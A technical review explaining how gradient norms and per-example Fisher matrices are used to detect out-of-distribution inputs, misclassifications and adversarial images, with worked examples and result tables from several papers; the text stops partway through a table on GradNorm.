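# Gradient and Fisher sensitivity norms as signals of unfamiliar inputs and unreliable predictions

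## What is measured and what it is supposed to detect

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, even when the input belongs to none of the classes. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung et al., 2022) gives the example of a network that learned to read handwritten digits and then receives a picture of a cat. The network still returns ten probabilities, and they need not look unusual.

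Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data; an input that does is in-distribution. Work on detecting OOD inputs developed alongside anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) complain in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that these fields studied much the same problem with little contact between them. Most detectors use the network's output probabilities or its internal activations. A smaller group uses sensitivity, which summarizes in a single number how strongly the output for an input depends on each of the network's parameters.

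Researchers disagree about what that number indicates, and even about its direction. Some expect unfamiliar inputs to give larger values, while GradNorm, a detector from 2021, relies on familiar inputs giving larger ones. Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides often compute different numbers, so the definitions matter more here than usual.

### The gradient for one input

Write θ for the network's parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable weights that training sets. For an input x the network first computes one raw score per class, f₁ to f_C, known as logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

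p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_C))

Training compares these probabilities with the correct label y through the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, which is near zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near one and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The parameter gradient is the vector of derivatives of this loss with respect to every entry of θ. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss for this input would change if that one weight changed slightly.

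The gradient norm is the length of this vector, measured either by the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, or by the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The derivatives can cover all the parameters or only those of the last layer, and Igoe and colleagues test both versions of each score they study. This report calls any such number a "sensitivity norm", whichever norm and layers are used.

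### Supplying a label

The loss needs a label, and a test input has none, so whoever computes the gradient has to make one up. The choice can change the gradient greatly. With cross-entropy, the label's effect can be worked out by hand, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a one in the place of the supplied label and zeros elsewhere (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025, *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*).

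Suppose a three-class network receives two separate inputs. It is fairly confident about the first, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and unsure about the second, with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the supplied label is the predicted class, the logit gradient for the confident input is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), with an L1 norm of 0.4. For the same input, a uniform target, which gives each class a third, produces a gradient of (0.47, −0.23, −0.23) and a norm of 0.93. Another option is to compute the norm for each possible label and average the results, weighting each norm by the probability the network gives that label.

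| Label supplied | Confident input | Unsure input |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Uniform target | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Average over the model's own prediction | 0.68 | 1.32 |

The unsure input has the larger gradient when the target is the predicted class, and by far the smaller one when the target is uniform. Only the target differs between the rows. These are gradients at the logits, and the full parameter gradient also depends on how the logits respond to each weight, which varies by input. The reversal still occurs in real networks. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, measured last-layer gradients on an ImageNet classifier and found that in-distribution images had larger norms than out-of-distribution images under a uniform target, and smaller norms under the predicted class.

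Some methods use other labels. Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use "confounding labels", which differ from every label the network saw in training. *Gradient-based Novelty Detection Boosted by Self-supervised Binary Classification* (2021) describes an experiment that kept the predicted label for in-distribution inputs and used a single pre-selected class for OOD ones. This moved the OOD scores away from the in-distribution scores and markedly improved detection. Choosing labels this way requires already knowing which inputs are OOD, so the method adds a separate binary classifier to make a first guess, and some of the separation therefore comes from that guess.

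It also matters whether one averages before or after taking the norm. Huang and colleagues' uniform target amounts to averaging the gradients for all the labels and then taking the norm, while Igoe and colleagues propose taking each norm first. The order matters most when the labels are weighted by the model's own predicted probabilities, because the average gradient is then exactly zero. The weighted gradients add up to the derivative of the sum of the probabilities, and that sum is always one. Igoe and colleagues still include the squared norm of this average among their scores and report that it separates familiar from unfamiliar images better than chance. In exact arithmetic the score is zero for every input, so the signal presumably came from rounding error or from code that departed from the formula.

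### The per-example Fisher matrix

Averaging over the model's own prediction has a longer history than OOD detection, by way of the Fisher information matrix. For a single input, Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, define the per-example Fisher matrix as

F(x) = E[ g_y g_yᵀ ], with g_y = ∇ log p_θ(y|x) and y drawn from p_θ(y|x)

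Here g_y is the gradient of the log-probability of label y, and g_y g_yᵀ is the matrix of products of every pair of its entries. E is the average over labels, each weighted by the probability the network gives it. The calculation does not use the true label. Matena and Raffel prefer the averaged matrix to a single gradient because the gradient of one log-probability captures only part of what the network does with an input.

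The matrix has a concrete reading. Suppose someone nudges the parameters by a small vector d. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, then satisfies

KL(p_θ, p_θ+d) ≈ ½ dᵀF(x)d

F(x) determines how much a small parameter change affects the prediction for this input, and which directions in parameter space affect it most. The expansion has no term linear in d because the divergence is zero at d = 0 and never negative.

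A matrix is still not a single number. The most common way to get one is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry of g_y g_yᵀ is the square of one entry of g_y, so the diagonal sums to the squared L2 norm of the gradient, and averaging over labels gives

tr F(x) = E[ ‖g_y‖² ]

The trace is therefore the expected squared gradient norm when the label is drawn from the model's own prediction. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same identity, averaged over a data set, and estimates the trace by sampling labels from the network's output. Dangel and colleagues call gradients with such sampled labels "would-be" gradients. By the KL relation, if d is random noise with variance σ² in every parameter, the prediction changes by about ½σ² tr F(x) in KL divergence on average, so the trace also measures sensitivity to random parameter changes that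 favor no direction.

The Frobenius norm of F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, including those off the diagonal. The eigenvalues of F give the sensitivity along each of its principal directions. The trace is the sum of these eigenvalues, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose one input has a single nonzero eigenvalue, equal to 4, and another has four nonzero eigenvalues, each equal to 1. Both have a trace of 4, but their Frobenius norms are 4 and 2. Two papers that both report "the size of the Fisher matrix" may therefore rank the same inputs differently. With only two classes, the trace and the Frobenius norm are equal, because the gradients for the two labels point along the same line and F has just one nonzero eigenvalue.

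F is too large to build in full for most deep networks, because its size grows with the square of the number of parameters (*Fishers for Free?*, 2025). For the 360-million-parameter language model that Matena and Raffel study, F for a single input would have about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ entries. Matena and Raffel instead store a much smaller matrix G, with one row per possible label. The row for label y is the gradient g_y multiplied by the square root of that label's probability, so F = GᵀG exactly. In a two-class task, G has 720 million entries for the same model, which is manageable, and they compress it further with random projections.

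Both norms can be computed directly from G. The trace of F is the sum of G's squared entries, and the Frobenius norm of F equals that of GGᵀ, a matrix with only as many rows and columns as there are labels. When the labels are all the tokens in a language model's vocabulary, even G has tens of thousands of rows. In their question-answering experiment, Matena and Raffel replace these rows with 16 random mixtures of them and then keep the four strongest directions. They do this for NPEFF, a method that writes each input's Fisher matrix as a weighted sum of shared components. The truncation is a drawback when only a norm is needed, because dropping directions can only lower the trace. An older shortcut that takes less computation keeps only the diagonal of F, which gives the trace but not the Frobenius norm.

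The term "Fisher" is also used inconsistently. Many machine-learning papers use the "empirical Fisher", which replaces labels drawn from the model with the true training labels. Statisticians often use the same name for what machine-learning researchers call the Fisher. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that the machine-learning version is not an estimate of the Fisher, and that the two are close only to the extent that the model's predictions match the process that generated the data. The paper is about optimisation, but the problem is more serious for anomaly detection, which focuses on the inputs where the model's predictions are least likely to match reality. When the network is confidently wrong about an input, the Fisher trace is small, as far as the last layer's probabilities determine it, while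 the gradient under the true label is large. Only the Fisher trace can be computed at test time, because the true label is not available.

### Three different targets

Papers variously claim that sensitivity norms detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, hard inputs and wrong answers. Here, an input is hard when the network or a careful human could reasonably hesitate between labels. A wrong answer is a prediction that differs from the correct label.

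An input can be OOD, hard or wrongly answered without being either of the other two. Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs of cats and dogs. A cartoon of a cat is OOD because the training data held no cartoons, but if the network answers "cat" with probability 0.98, the input is neither hard nor wrongly answered. An ordinary photograph of a dog half hidden behind a sofa may be hard, yet it is in-distribution and the network may get it right. The network may also call a clear photograph of a dog a cat, with high confidence.

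Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that uncertainty about which label to assign differs from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution, and that detectors which measure the first and report it as the second make errors that no tuning can remove. For example, a cat-versus-dog classifier will confidently label an airplane that happens to share the features it uses to separate the two classes. They criticize detectors based on outputs and features, but parameter gradients come from the same trained network, and it is hard to see how they could recover a distinction that training gave the network no reason to learn. Gradients might help where earlier layers hold information that the last layer discards.

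The kind of shift also matters. The cartoon cat is a covariate shift, in which the input looks different but its correct label is still available. The airplane is a semantic shift, in which the correct class is missing from the list. Researchers further divide semantic shifts into near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs, which do not. Most gradient-based detection work uses semantic shifts, and Huang and colleagues choose test sets whose classes do not overlap with the training classes. Every answer the model can give to an OOD input in such benchmarks is wrong, so a high detection score is little evidence that the method can find mistakes on ordinary inputs.

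Some papers keep the tasks separate. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) runs one test that separates correct from incorrect predictions on the normal test set and another that separates normal from OOD inputs. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) addresses a different problem, estimating a network's accuracy on a whole shifted test set that has the same classes as the training data. It evaluates its method by how well the estimates correlate with true accuracy. A good correlation across test sets does not imply that the method can identify which individual inputs the network misclassified.

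### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each input an anomaly score and rejects inputs that score above a chosen threshold. The two most common measures of detector performance in the literature are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input gets a higher anomaly score than a random in-distribution one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

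Suppose 20 in-distribution inputs have anomaly scores of 1 through 20, one at each integer, and five OOD inputs score 12.5, 18.5, 19.5, 25 and 30. The OOD inputs score higher than 12, 18, 19, 20 and 20 of the in-distribution inputs, which is 89 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. To accept 95% of the in-distribution inputs, the threshold must be just above 19. Two of the five OOD inputs fall below it, so the FPR95 is 40%.

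A second detector gives the in-distribution inputs the same scores but scores one OOD input at 0.5 and the other four above 20. Its AUROC is lower, at 0.80, but its FPR95 is better, at 20%. The two measures can therefore rank methods differently, so a comparison that reports only one of them deserves some suspicion. A detector can also have a respectable AUROC but a very poor FPR95. In Huang and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a detector based on the network's top probability averaged an AUROC of 0.79 and an FPR95 of 77%.

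A score with an AUROC of 0.2 is as informative as one with 0.8, because flipping its sign turns 0.2 into 0.8, but a user who has no OOD examples cannot know that the sign needs flipping. The proper sign for sensitivity norms is disputed, so the researcher has to fix it before looking at the results.

Any gradient-based detector also has to beat cheaper scores that need no gradient. Three of these recur throughout the literature:

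- Maximum softmax probability (MSP) takes the probability of the predicted class and treats a low value as a sign of trouble.
- The energy score condenses the logits into one number, −log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_C)), which is higher when the logits are low overall.
- The Mahalanobis score measures how far the feature vector h, the activations fed into the last layer, lies from the nearest class average in the training data, with distances scaled by how much the features normally vary in each direction.

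MSP has been a standard baseline for neural networks longer than the others, and Li and colleagues consider it close to the state of the art even on newer benchmarks. The Mahalanobis score is more erratic. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the score reached an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats. On one of Huang and colleagues' four ImageNet test sets, a collection of nature photographs, its AUROC was 0.46, slightly below the chance level of 0.5.

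## The view that unfamiliar inputs produce larger gradients

Training repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters against the gradient of the loss until further steps stop helping. The gradient should then be small for inputs like those in the training data. On this view, a large gradient norm is a sign that an input is unfamiliar, because fitting it would take a large change to the parameters, which suggests that the network has not learned something the input contains. The norm also has an advantage over scores that use only the output probabilities, because it covers every layer. Two inputs can receive the same probabilities even though fitting one of them would require far more change in the earlier layers.

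The main experiments behind this view date from 2018 to 2024. They used image classifiers and generators that are small by 2026 standards, so they do not show whether the pattern holds in larger, more recent models.

### The analogy with linear regression

Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, motivate the idea with linear regression. When someone fits a straight line to data, some points pull on the line much harder than others. Statisticians measure this pull with the hat value, or leverage, of a point. It is the derivative dŷ/dy, the distance the fitted line moves at that point when the point's own y moves by one unit. For a line through n points,

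h_i = 1/n + (x_i − x̄)² / Σ_j (x_j − x̄)²

so a point far from the average x̄ has high leverage.

Suppose the training data are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), which lie exactly on the line y = x, and a fifth point is added 5 units below the line. If the new point is at x = 2.5, in the middle of the data, its leverage is 0.2, and refitting lowers the whole line by 1 but does not change its slope. If it is at x = 10, its leverage is 0.92, and refitting cuts the slope from 1 to 0.4. The line then passes 0.4 above the new point and misses all four original points.

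The gradient shows the difference before any refitting. With the loss ½(ŷ − y)², the gradient with respect to the intercept and slope is (ŷ − y)·(1, x). The error is 5 in both cases, but the gradient norm is about 13 at x = 2.5 and about 50 at x = 10.

But the analogy is imperfect. At x = 0 the same error gives a gradient norm of only 5, even though this input lies outside the training range and has a leverage of 0.6. Unlike leverage, which depends on distance from the training data, the raw norm here depends on distance from zero. This is one reason some researchers weight the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix.

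The second gap is in the claim that training drives gradients to zero. At a minimum of the loss, the *average* gradient over the training data is zero, but individual gradients can be large and cancel. Take a model with one parameter, the logit of a coin's probability p of landing heads. The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p for heads and −p for tails. If the coin is fair and the model has learned this, further training cannot improve its predictions, but the gradient norm is still 0.5 on every toss. For a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, the norm is 0.01 on nearly every toss. Individual gradients vanish only where the model predicts its training data almost perfectly. Many classifiers come close to that on their training labels, but a model of images or text cannot, because much of its data is unpredictable.

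### Tests on classifiers

Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018) were early to test the idea, in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*. They take the network's predicted class as the label and compute the gradient of its negative log-probability. They interpret a large norm as "re-learning stress", meaning that the network would need major re-learning if its prediction were true. In the survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), Rottmann restates the hypothesis that wrong predictions should conflict with the network's knowledge more than correct ones do.

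Oberdiek and colleagues trained a small network, with three convolutional layers and one output layer, on 60,000 handwritten digits. They tested it on 200,000 new digits, 20,000 handwritten letters, gray-scale photographs from CIFAR-10, and images of random noise. They computed the gradient's L1 and L2 norms, minimum, maximum and several other statistics, for single layers and for the whole network. The table gives AUROCs for separating correctly classified digits from everything else, averaged over ten trained networks. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes.

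| Score | Misclassified digits | Letters | Photographs | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.978 | 0.876 | 0.991 | 0.930 |
| Entropy | 0.977 | 0.884 | 0.994 | 0.935 |
| L2 gradient norm | 0.978 | 0.873 | 0.983 | 0.911 |

The norm detects unfamiliar images well, but the two scores that need no gradient do as well or slightly better in every column. The choice of label explains much of this. When the label is the predicted class, the logit gradient is near zero whenever the network is confident, and by the chain rule the gradient in every other layer usually is too. An input that the network confidently misclassifies therefore produces almost no re-learning stress, although a better detector would be most useful for such inputs.

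Oberdiek and colleagues got more from the gradients by feeding the statistics from all the layers, together with the entropy, into a second classifier that predicts whether the first one is right. A small neural network trained for this on digits alone did badly on unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 0.806 over five kinds of them, compared with 0.958 for the maximum softmax probability. Adding 200 images of uniform noise to its training data raised its AUROC to 0.955, and adding 200 photographs and 200 characters from other alphabets as well raised it to 0.966. That is 0.006 higher than entropy alone, and by then the training data included three of the five kinds of test image.

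In *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Lee and AlRegib (2020) replace the predicted label with a confounding label that marks every class as correct. They use binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. They argue that a familiar input requires the network only to connect existing features to this unfamiliar label, while an unfamiliar input also requires it to learn new features. Igoe and colleagues later disputed this explanation. There may be a simpler one: with an all-ones label, the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is largest in magnitude when that logit is low, so some of the signal could come from the overall level of the logits, which the energy score captures without a gradient.

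Lee and AlRegib compute a squared L2 norm of the gradient for each layer's weights and another for its biases, without combining them into one number. Their network is a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers. They first trained it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared new digits with images from four other collections. The digits gave clearly smaller gradients, while the loss values of the collections overlapped. This is direct evidence for the view, although distinguishing digits from color photographs is one of the easiest OOD detection tasks.

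Lee and AlRegib's headline results are less direct evidence that unfamiliar inputs produce larger gradients. For each pair of familiar and unfamiliar collections, they trained a small detector network on gradients from both and tested it on held-out images from the same two. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as the unfamiliar data, they report an AUROC of 0.998, against 0.971 for the best version of the Mahalanobis score. On TinyImageNet, whose photographs look much more like CIFAR-10's, the gradients score 0.932 and Mahalanobis scores 0.997. Such a detector would work just as well if the unfamiliar images had *smaller* gradients, so the results show that the gradients of two known collections differ, which is a weaker claim than that a large norm would identify images from a collection not used in training.

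The same caution applies to their tests on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, snow or haze, the method scored above 0.997 for every listed corruption, even at the mildest of five levels. On traffic sign images, it scored only 0.50 for noise and 0.51 for a dirty lens at the mildest level, but above 0.94 for both at the strongest. The Mahalanobis score did worse on the mild corruptions and better on several strong ones. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) uses the same kind of label and the same list of squared norms.

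### Why likelihoods fail in generative models

A generative model learns the distribution of the training inputs themselves, so it gives any input x a log-likelihood, log p_θ(x), or an approximation to one. The gradient of this quantity can be computed at test time without the made-up label that a classifier requires.

Rejecting inputs with a low likelihood, without using the gradient, is not a reliable way to detect unfamiliar inputs to such a model. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues showed that image models trained on CIFAR-10 gave *higher* likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. Dauncey and colleagues reproduced the failure with Glow, which turns random noise into images through a series of invertible steps, and with a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise gradually. The order in which a model ranked the image collections by likelihood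 depended surprisingly little on which collection it was trained on.

Dauncey explains how this can happen in a companion blog post, *Per-Sample Gradients Show What Your Generative Model Knows*. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 10,000 tosses is all heads, but about 99.99% of the time the sequence will have between 5,800 and 6,200 heads. Seeing all heads would be a shock, even though that sequence is about 2²³⁴⁰ times more likely than a typical one. In image models, smooth and simple pictures are like the all-heads sequence. A picture of one constant color gets the highest likelihood, and the likelihoods closely track how well ordinary image compression shrinks a file.

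Nalisnick and colleagues responded with the typicality test, which rejects an input when its log-likelihood is too far above or below the average for familiar data. The test catches the all-heads sequence but misses 6,000 heads followed by 4,000 tails, which has a typical likelihood despite its obviously unusual structure. It also misses nearly all the celebrity portraits in the CelebA dataset when the model was trained on CIFAR-10, because their likelihoods fall in the normal range.

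Likelihoods have another defect when the data are continuous. The likelihood of an image is a probability density, meaning probability per unit of volume in the space of possible images, and volume depends on how one writes the image down. Let T be an invertible change of representation, such as the change from red-green-blue (RGB) values to hue, saturation and brightness. The density of the same image under the same model becomes

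log p_θ(T(x)) = log p_θ(x) − log |∂T/∂x|

where the last term measures how much T stretches volumes near x. Dauncey and colleagues computed this term for 20 CIFAR-10 images and found that the change in color coding alone shifted the likelihood by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the image. For comparison, the average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiment was 1.07 bits. A detector that uses likelihood could therefore change its mind about an image because someone saved the colors in a different format.

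The gradient does not have this problem, and the proof takes one line. The stretching term depends on x and T but contains no θ, so it disappears when one differentiates with respect to θ:

∇_θ log p_θ(T(x)) = ∇_θ log p_θ(x)

Dauncey and colleagues prove the same for variational autoencoders (VAEs), another type of generative model, which give only a lower bound on the likelihood. The result removes one arbitrary influence on the score, but it applies to a single model expressed in two coordinate systems. A network designed from scratch for the other color format may learn something different. The proof also does not imply that unfamiliar images have larger gradients, which must be tested by experiment.

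### Combining the norms of separate layers

Dauncey and colleagues argue against the simplest next step, taking the L2 norm of the whole gradient, because the layers differ so much in scale. Their Glow model has 1,353 layers and their diffusion model has 276, and typical gradient norms vary between layers by orders of magnitude. Suppose the squared norm is about 1,000,000 in one layer and about 1 in another. An image that raises the second to 100 is extremely unusual for that layer, but it changes the total by about 0.01%, far less than the ordinary variation in the large layer.

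A layer's scale is also a poor indicator of its importance. As Dauncey's post points out, dividing a parameter by ten and multiplying it by ten again inside the network leaves the model's predictions unchanged but makes the gradient for that parameter ten times larger.

In principle, the Fisher matrix of the whole model corrects for such differences. For a generative model, the matrix averages over images that the model itself produces, so it describes the model rather than any one input. It is again too large to build (some 7,700 terabytes for Glow's 44 million parameters), so Dauncey and colleagues replace it, within each layer, with a single number times the identity matrix. They justify this with small samples of the matrix, in which the diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as the others. This is fairly weak support, because in a sample of 50 parameters each diagonal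 entry shares its row with 49 others, which together can outweigh it. With the approximation, the method needs little computation, because it uses only the squared L2 norm of each layer's gradient.

The method then has three steps:

1. For each layer j, compute f_j, the squared L2 norm of the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to that layer's parameters.
2. On a set of familiar images held back from training, find the mean μ_j and the variance σ_j² of log f_j.
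3. For a new image, add up how far each layer lies from its normal value:

S(x) = Σ_j (log f_j − μ_j)² / (2σ_j²) + constant

This score is the negative log-density of independent normal distributions, one per layer. In theory, log f_j should be roughly normal, and the histograms are consistent with this. The independence assumption is inaccurate for neighboring layers, whose norms are strongly correlated, but the correlation fades quickly with distance. Multiplying all the parameters of a layer by a constant shifts log f_j and μ_j equally, so the score does not change. The method also has no settings to tune.

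Because of the square, S rises when a layer's gradient is either unusually small or unusually large. Dauncey and colleagues started from the intuition that unfamiliar images give larger gradients, and their plots show that this generally holds layer by layer. But their detector tests whether the norms are abnormal in either direction, so good results for it support the usefulness of gradient norms more than the claim that unfamiliar inputs produce larger gradients.

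### Results against the typicality test

Dauncey and colleagues trained each type of model on five image collections in turn: SVHN, CelebA, CIFAR-10, a set of German traffic signs (GTSRB), and ImageNet32, a collection of small versions of varied photographs. They tested every model against the other four collections, which gives 20 pairings per model type. For the diffusion model they used only the last denoising step, because the full likelihood bound takes 1,000 steps and about a minute per image. They scored images one at a time and also in batches of five from the same collection. The table shows the average of the 20 AUROCs they published for each setting.

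| Model | Images per test | Typicality test | Layer-wise norms | Pairings in which the norms did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 1 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 17 of 20 |
| Glow | 5 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 15 of 20, one tie |
| Diffusion | 1 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 10 of 20 |
| Diffusion | 5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 11 of 20 |
| VAE | 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 15 of 20 |

The gain for Glow is large, partly because the typicality test fails outright on some dataset pairings. A Glow model trained on traffic signs separates them from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.99 using layer-wise norms and 0.35 using typicality. With the diffusion model, the two methods perform about equally on single images. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that Glow benefits from having more layers and so more norms to combine. They attribute the VAE's near-chance results to the model itself, whose generated images had the right colors but made little sense.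 If that is correct, the method needs a model that has learned its training data well.

The detector usually works well with models trained on narrow collections, such as traffic signs or faces, but not with models trained on varied photographs. When Glow was trained on ImageNet32, the AUROC was 0.44 for single CIFAR-10 images and 0.30 for celebrity faces. A value of 0.30 means that the detector usually scored the faces as *more* normal than new images from the model's own training collection. The diffusion model's AUROC for the faces was similarly low, at 0.36. It also reached only 0.56 on the well-known pairing of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where the typicality test reached 0.90.

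Dauncey and colleagues reply that no meaningful boundary separates CIFAR-10 from ImageNet32, so nobody should expect a detector to find one. That is fair for those two datasets, but less convincing for celebrity portraits, which anyone could tell apart from a general set of photographs after seeing a few of each.

Batches of five help a great deal, and there is a simple reason. The method adds the gradients of the images before it takes the norm. If each gradient varies around a mean m with total variance V, the expected squared norm of a sum of B independent gradients is

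B·V + B²·‖m‖²

For familiar images, m should be close to zero, because training has already made the changes that would help them on average. For unfamiliar images that share some unlearned structure, m is not zero, and in a batch of five its contribution grows 25-fold while the random part grows only 5-fold. The AUROC for celebrity faces rises from 0.30 to 0.85 with Glow trained on ImageNet32, but only from 0.36 to 0.42 with the diffusion model.

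Dauncey defines novelty as structure that a model has not learned but could learn. A driver who sees a skateboarder for the first time has something to learn, but a driver who sees a cloud of a new shape learns nothing from it, however improbable that exact shape was. He therefore expects small gradients for the cloud. As the fair coin example shows, this holds on average over many inputs but can fail for any single one. The theory therefore supports testing batches more strongly than testing single images, and a batch test is useful only to someone who knows that the inputs in a batch come from the same source.

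In this main benchmark, Dauncey and colleagues compare their method only with the typicality test. An appendix adds a small comparison for models trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, using other researchers' published figures for two likelihood-based scores. On handwritten digits, the Glow version of the gradient method scored 0.819, above WAIC's 0.766 but well below the 0.998 of a score by Serrà and colleagues, which corrects the likelihood for how easily an image compresses. With PixelCNN-family models instead of Glow, the gradient method did slightly better than Serrà and colleagues' score, at 0.979 against 0.967. Neither comparison includes two similar methods based on gradients and approximate Fisher matrices, by Choi and colleagues in 2021 and Bergamin and colleagues in 2022, and Dauncey and colleagues claim no advantage over them. They also did not test language models.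 The paper came out in 2024, but Dauncey wrote in his post that the work was already about two and a half years old.

### Fisher-based detection of adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier misclassifies it. If such images are still unusual for the network, sensitivity norms might reveal them.

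Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, test this with the per-example Fisher matrix over the network's parameters. They argue that a large Fisher matrix means the learned parameters are poorly adjusted to the input. They compare three measures of its size. The first is the trace. The second is vᵀF(x)v, where v is the parameter change from a single training step toward the predicted class. It approximates, up to a factor of ½, how far that step would move the prediction. The third is the same quantity with v rescaled to length one. Merging all the classes other than the predicted one into a single class saves computation.

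They attacked three image classifiers and recorded how well each measure separated the altered images from the originals. The trace did best in all three cases:

| Images | Accuracy before and after the attack | AUROC of the Fisher trace |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.5% → 52.5% | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% → 0.2% | 0.79 |
| Fruits-360 (116 kinds of fruit and vegetable) | 98.7% → 12.8% | 0.86 |

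These results are among the cleanest evidence for the view. Martin and Elster use a single number, fix in advance which direction signals an attack, and need no adversarial images to train a detector. The weakest result is on CIFAR-10, where the attack succeeded almost every time.

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, use the same name for a different matrix. They differentiate the log-probability with respect to the image's pixels and keep the parameters fixed, so their matrix measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the image. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which a small change to the pixels alters the prediction most, and they use it to build their own attack.

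They compute the 20 largest eigenvalues, which tend to be larger for adversarial images, and use them to train a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to separate adversarial images from normal and randomly noisy ones. Its AUROC against five attacks ranged from 0.93 to 0.99 on MNIST and from 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, it still scored between 0.89 and 0.99 when trained on one attack and tested on another. These figures are higher than Martin and Elster's, but this detector was trained on adversarial examples, and the attacks and networks differ. The detector also relies on sensitivity to pixels, so its results support the view about parameter gradients only indirectly.

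The two matrices do have a common part. Both can be written as

Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and J holds the derivatives of the logits, with respect to the parameters in Martin and Elster's case and the pixels in Zhao and colleagues'. The factor in the middle shrinks to zero as the network becomes certain of one class. An attack that pushes an image only just across the boundary between two classes leaves the network unsure, and that alone would raise both measures. Martin and Elster's curves do not include the maximum softmax probability, and Zhao and colleagues compare their detector with two other methods, one based on the density of features and one on Bayesian uncertainty. Neither paper therefore shows how much the derivatives in J add to plain confidence.

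An attacker who knows about the detector may also be able to evade it. Both papers use attacks designed to fool the classifier, without trying to keep the Fisher matrix small. Zhao and colleagues cite 2017 work by Carlini and Wagner, who got past several earlier detectors by including each detector in the attack's objective.

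## The view that familiar inputs produce larger gradients

GradNorm, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021, treats an image as unfamiliar when its gradient is small. This may still be compatible with the idea that unfamiliar inputs require large changes to the network, because GradNorm uses a different loss, and the loss strongly affects which inputs get larger gradients.

### How GradNorm works

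GradNorm works with an already trained classifier and needs no examples of unfamiliar images. It handles each test image in five steps:

1. Run the image through the network to get a probability p_k for each of the C classes.
2. Compute the KL divergence between the uniform distribution u, which gives every class 1/C, and the prediction: D_KL(u‖p) = −(1/C) Σ_k log p_k − log C.
3. Differentiate this divergence with respect to the weights of the last layer.
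4. Add up the absolute values of the derivatives, which gives the L1 norm.
5. Call the image OOD if the sum falls below a threshold, typically one that 95% of familiar images exceed.

The derivative of the divergence with respect to logit k is p_k − 1/C, and the weight that connects feature h_i to that logit has the derivative h_i(p_k − 1/C). If the network gives every class the same probability, all these derivatives are zero, because the prediction already matches the target. The more strongly the network favors one class, the further the prediction is from the target and the larger the gradient becomes. (The norm also grows with the size of the feature vector.)

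Huang and colleagues expect larger norms for familiar images because a classifier usually concentrates its probability on one class when an image resembles its training data. Igoe and colleagues point out that the method works only if the network is less certain about OOD images. An OOD image that the network labels confidently has a large gradient, so GradNorm may well classify it as familiar.

### Why the predicted class reverses the sign

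When the target is the predicted class, the same confident prediction is close to the target, so it gives a small gradient. The table shows the L1 norm of the logit gradient for three possible predictions by a classifier with 1,000 classes.

| Prediction | Uniform target | Predicted class as target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 1.80 | 0.20 |
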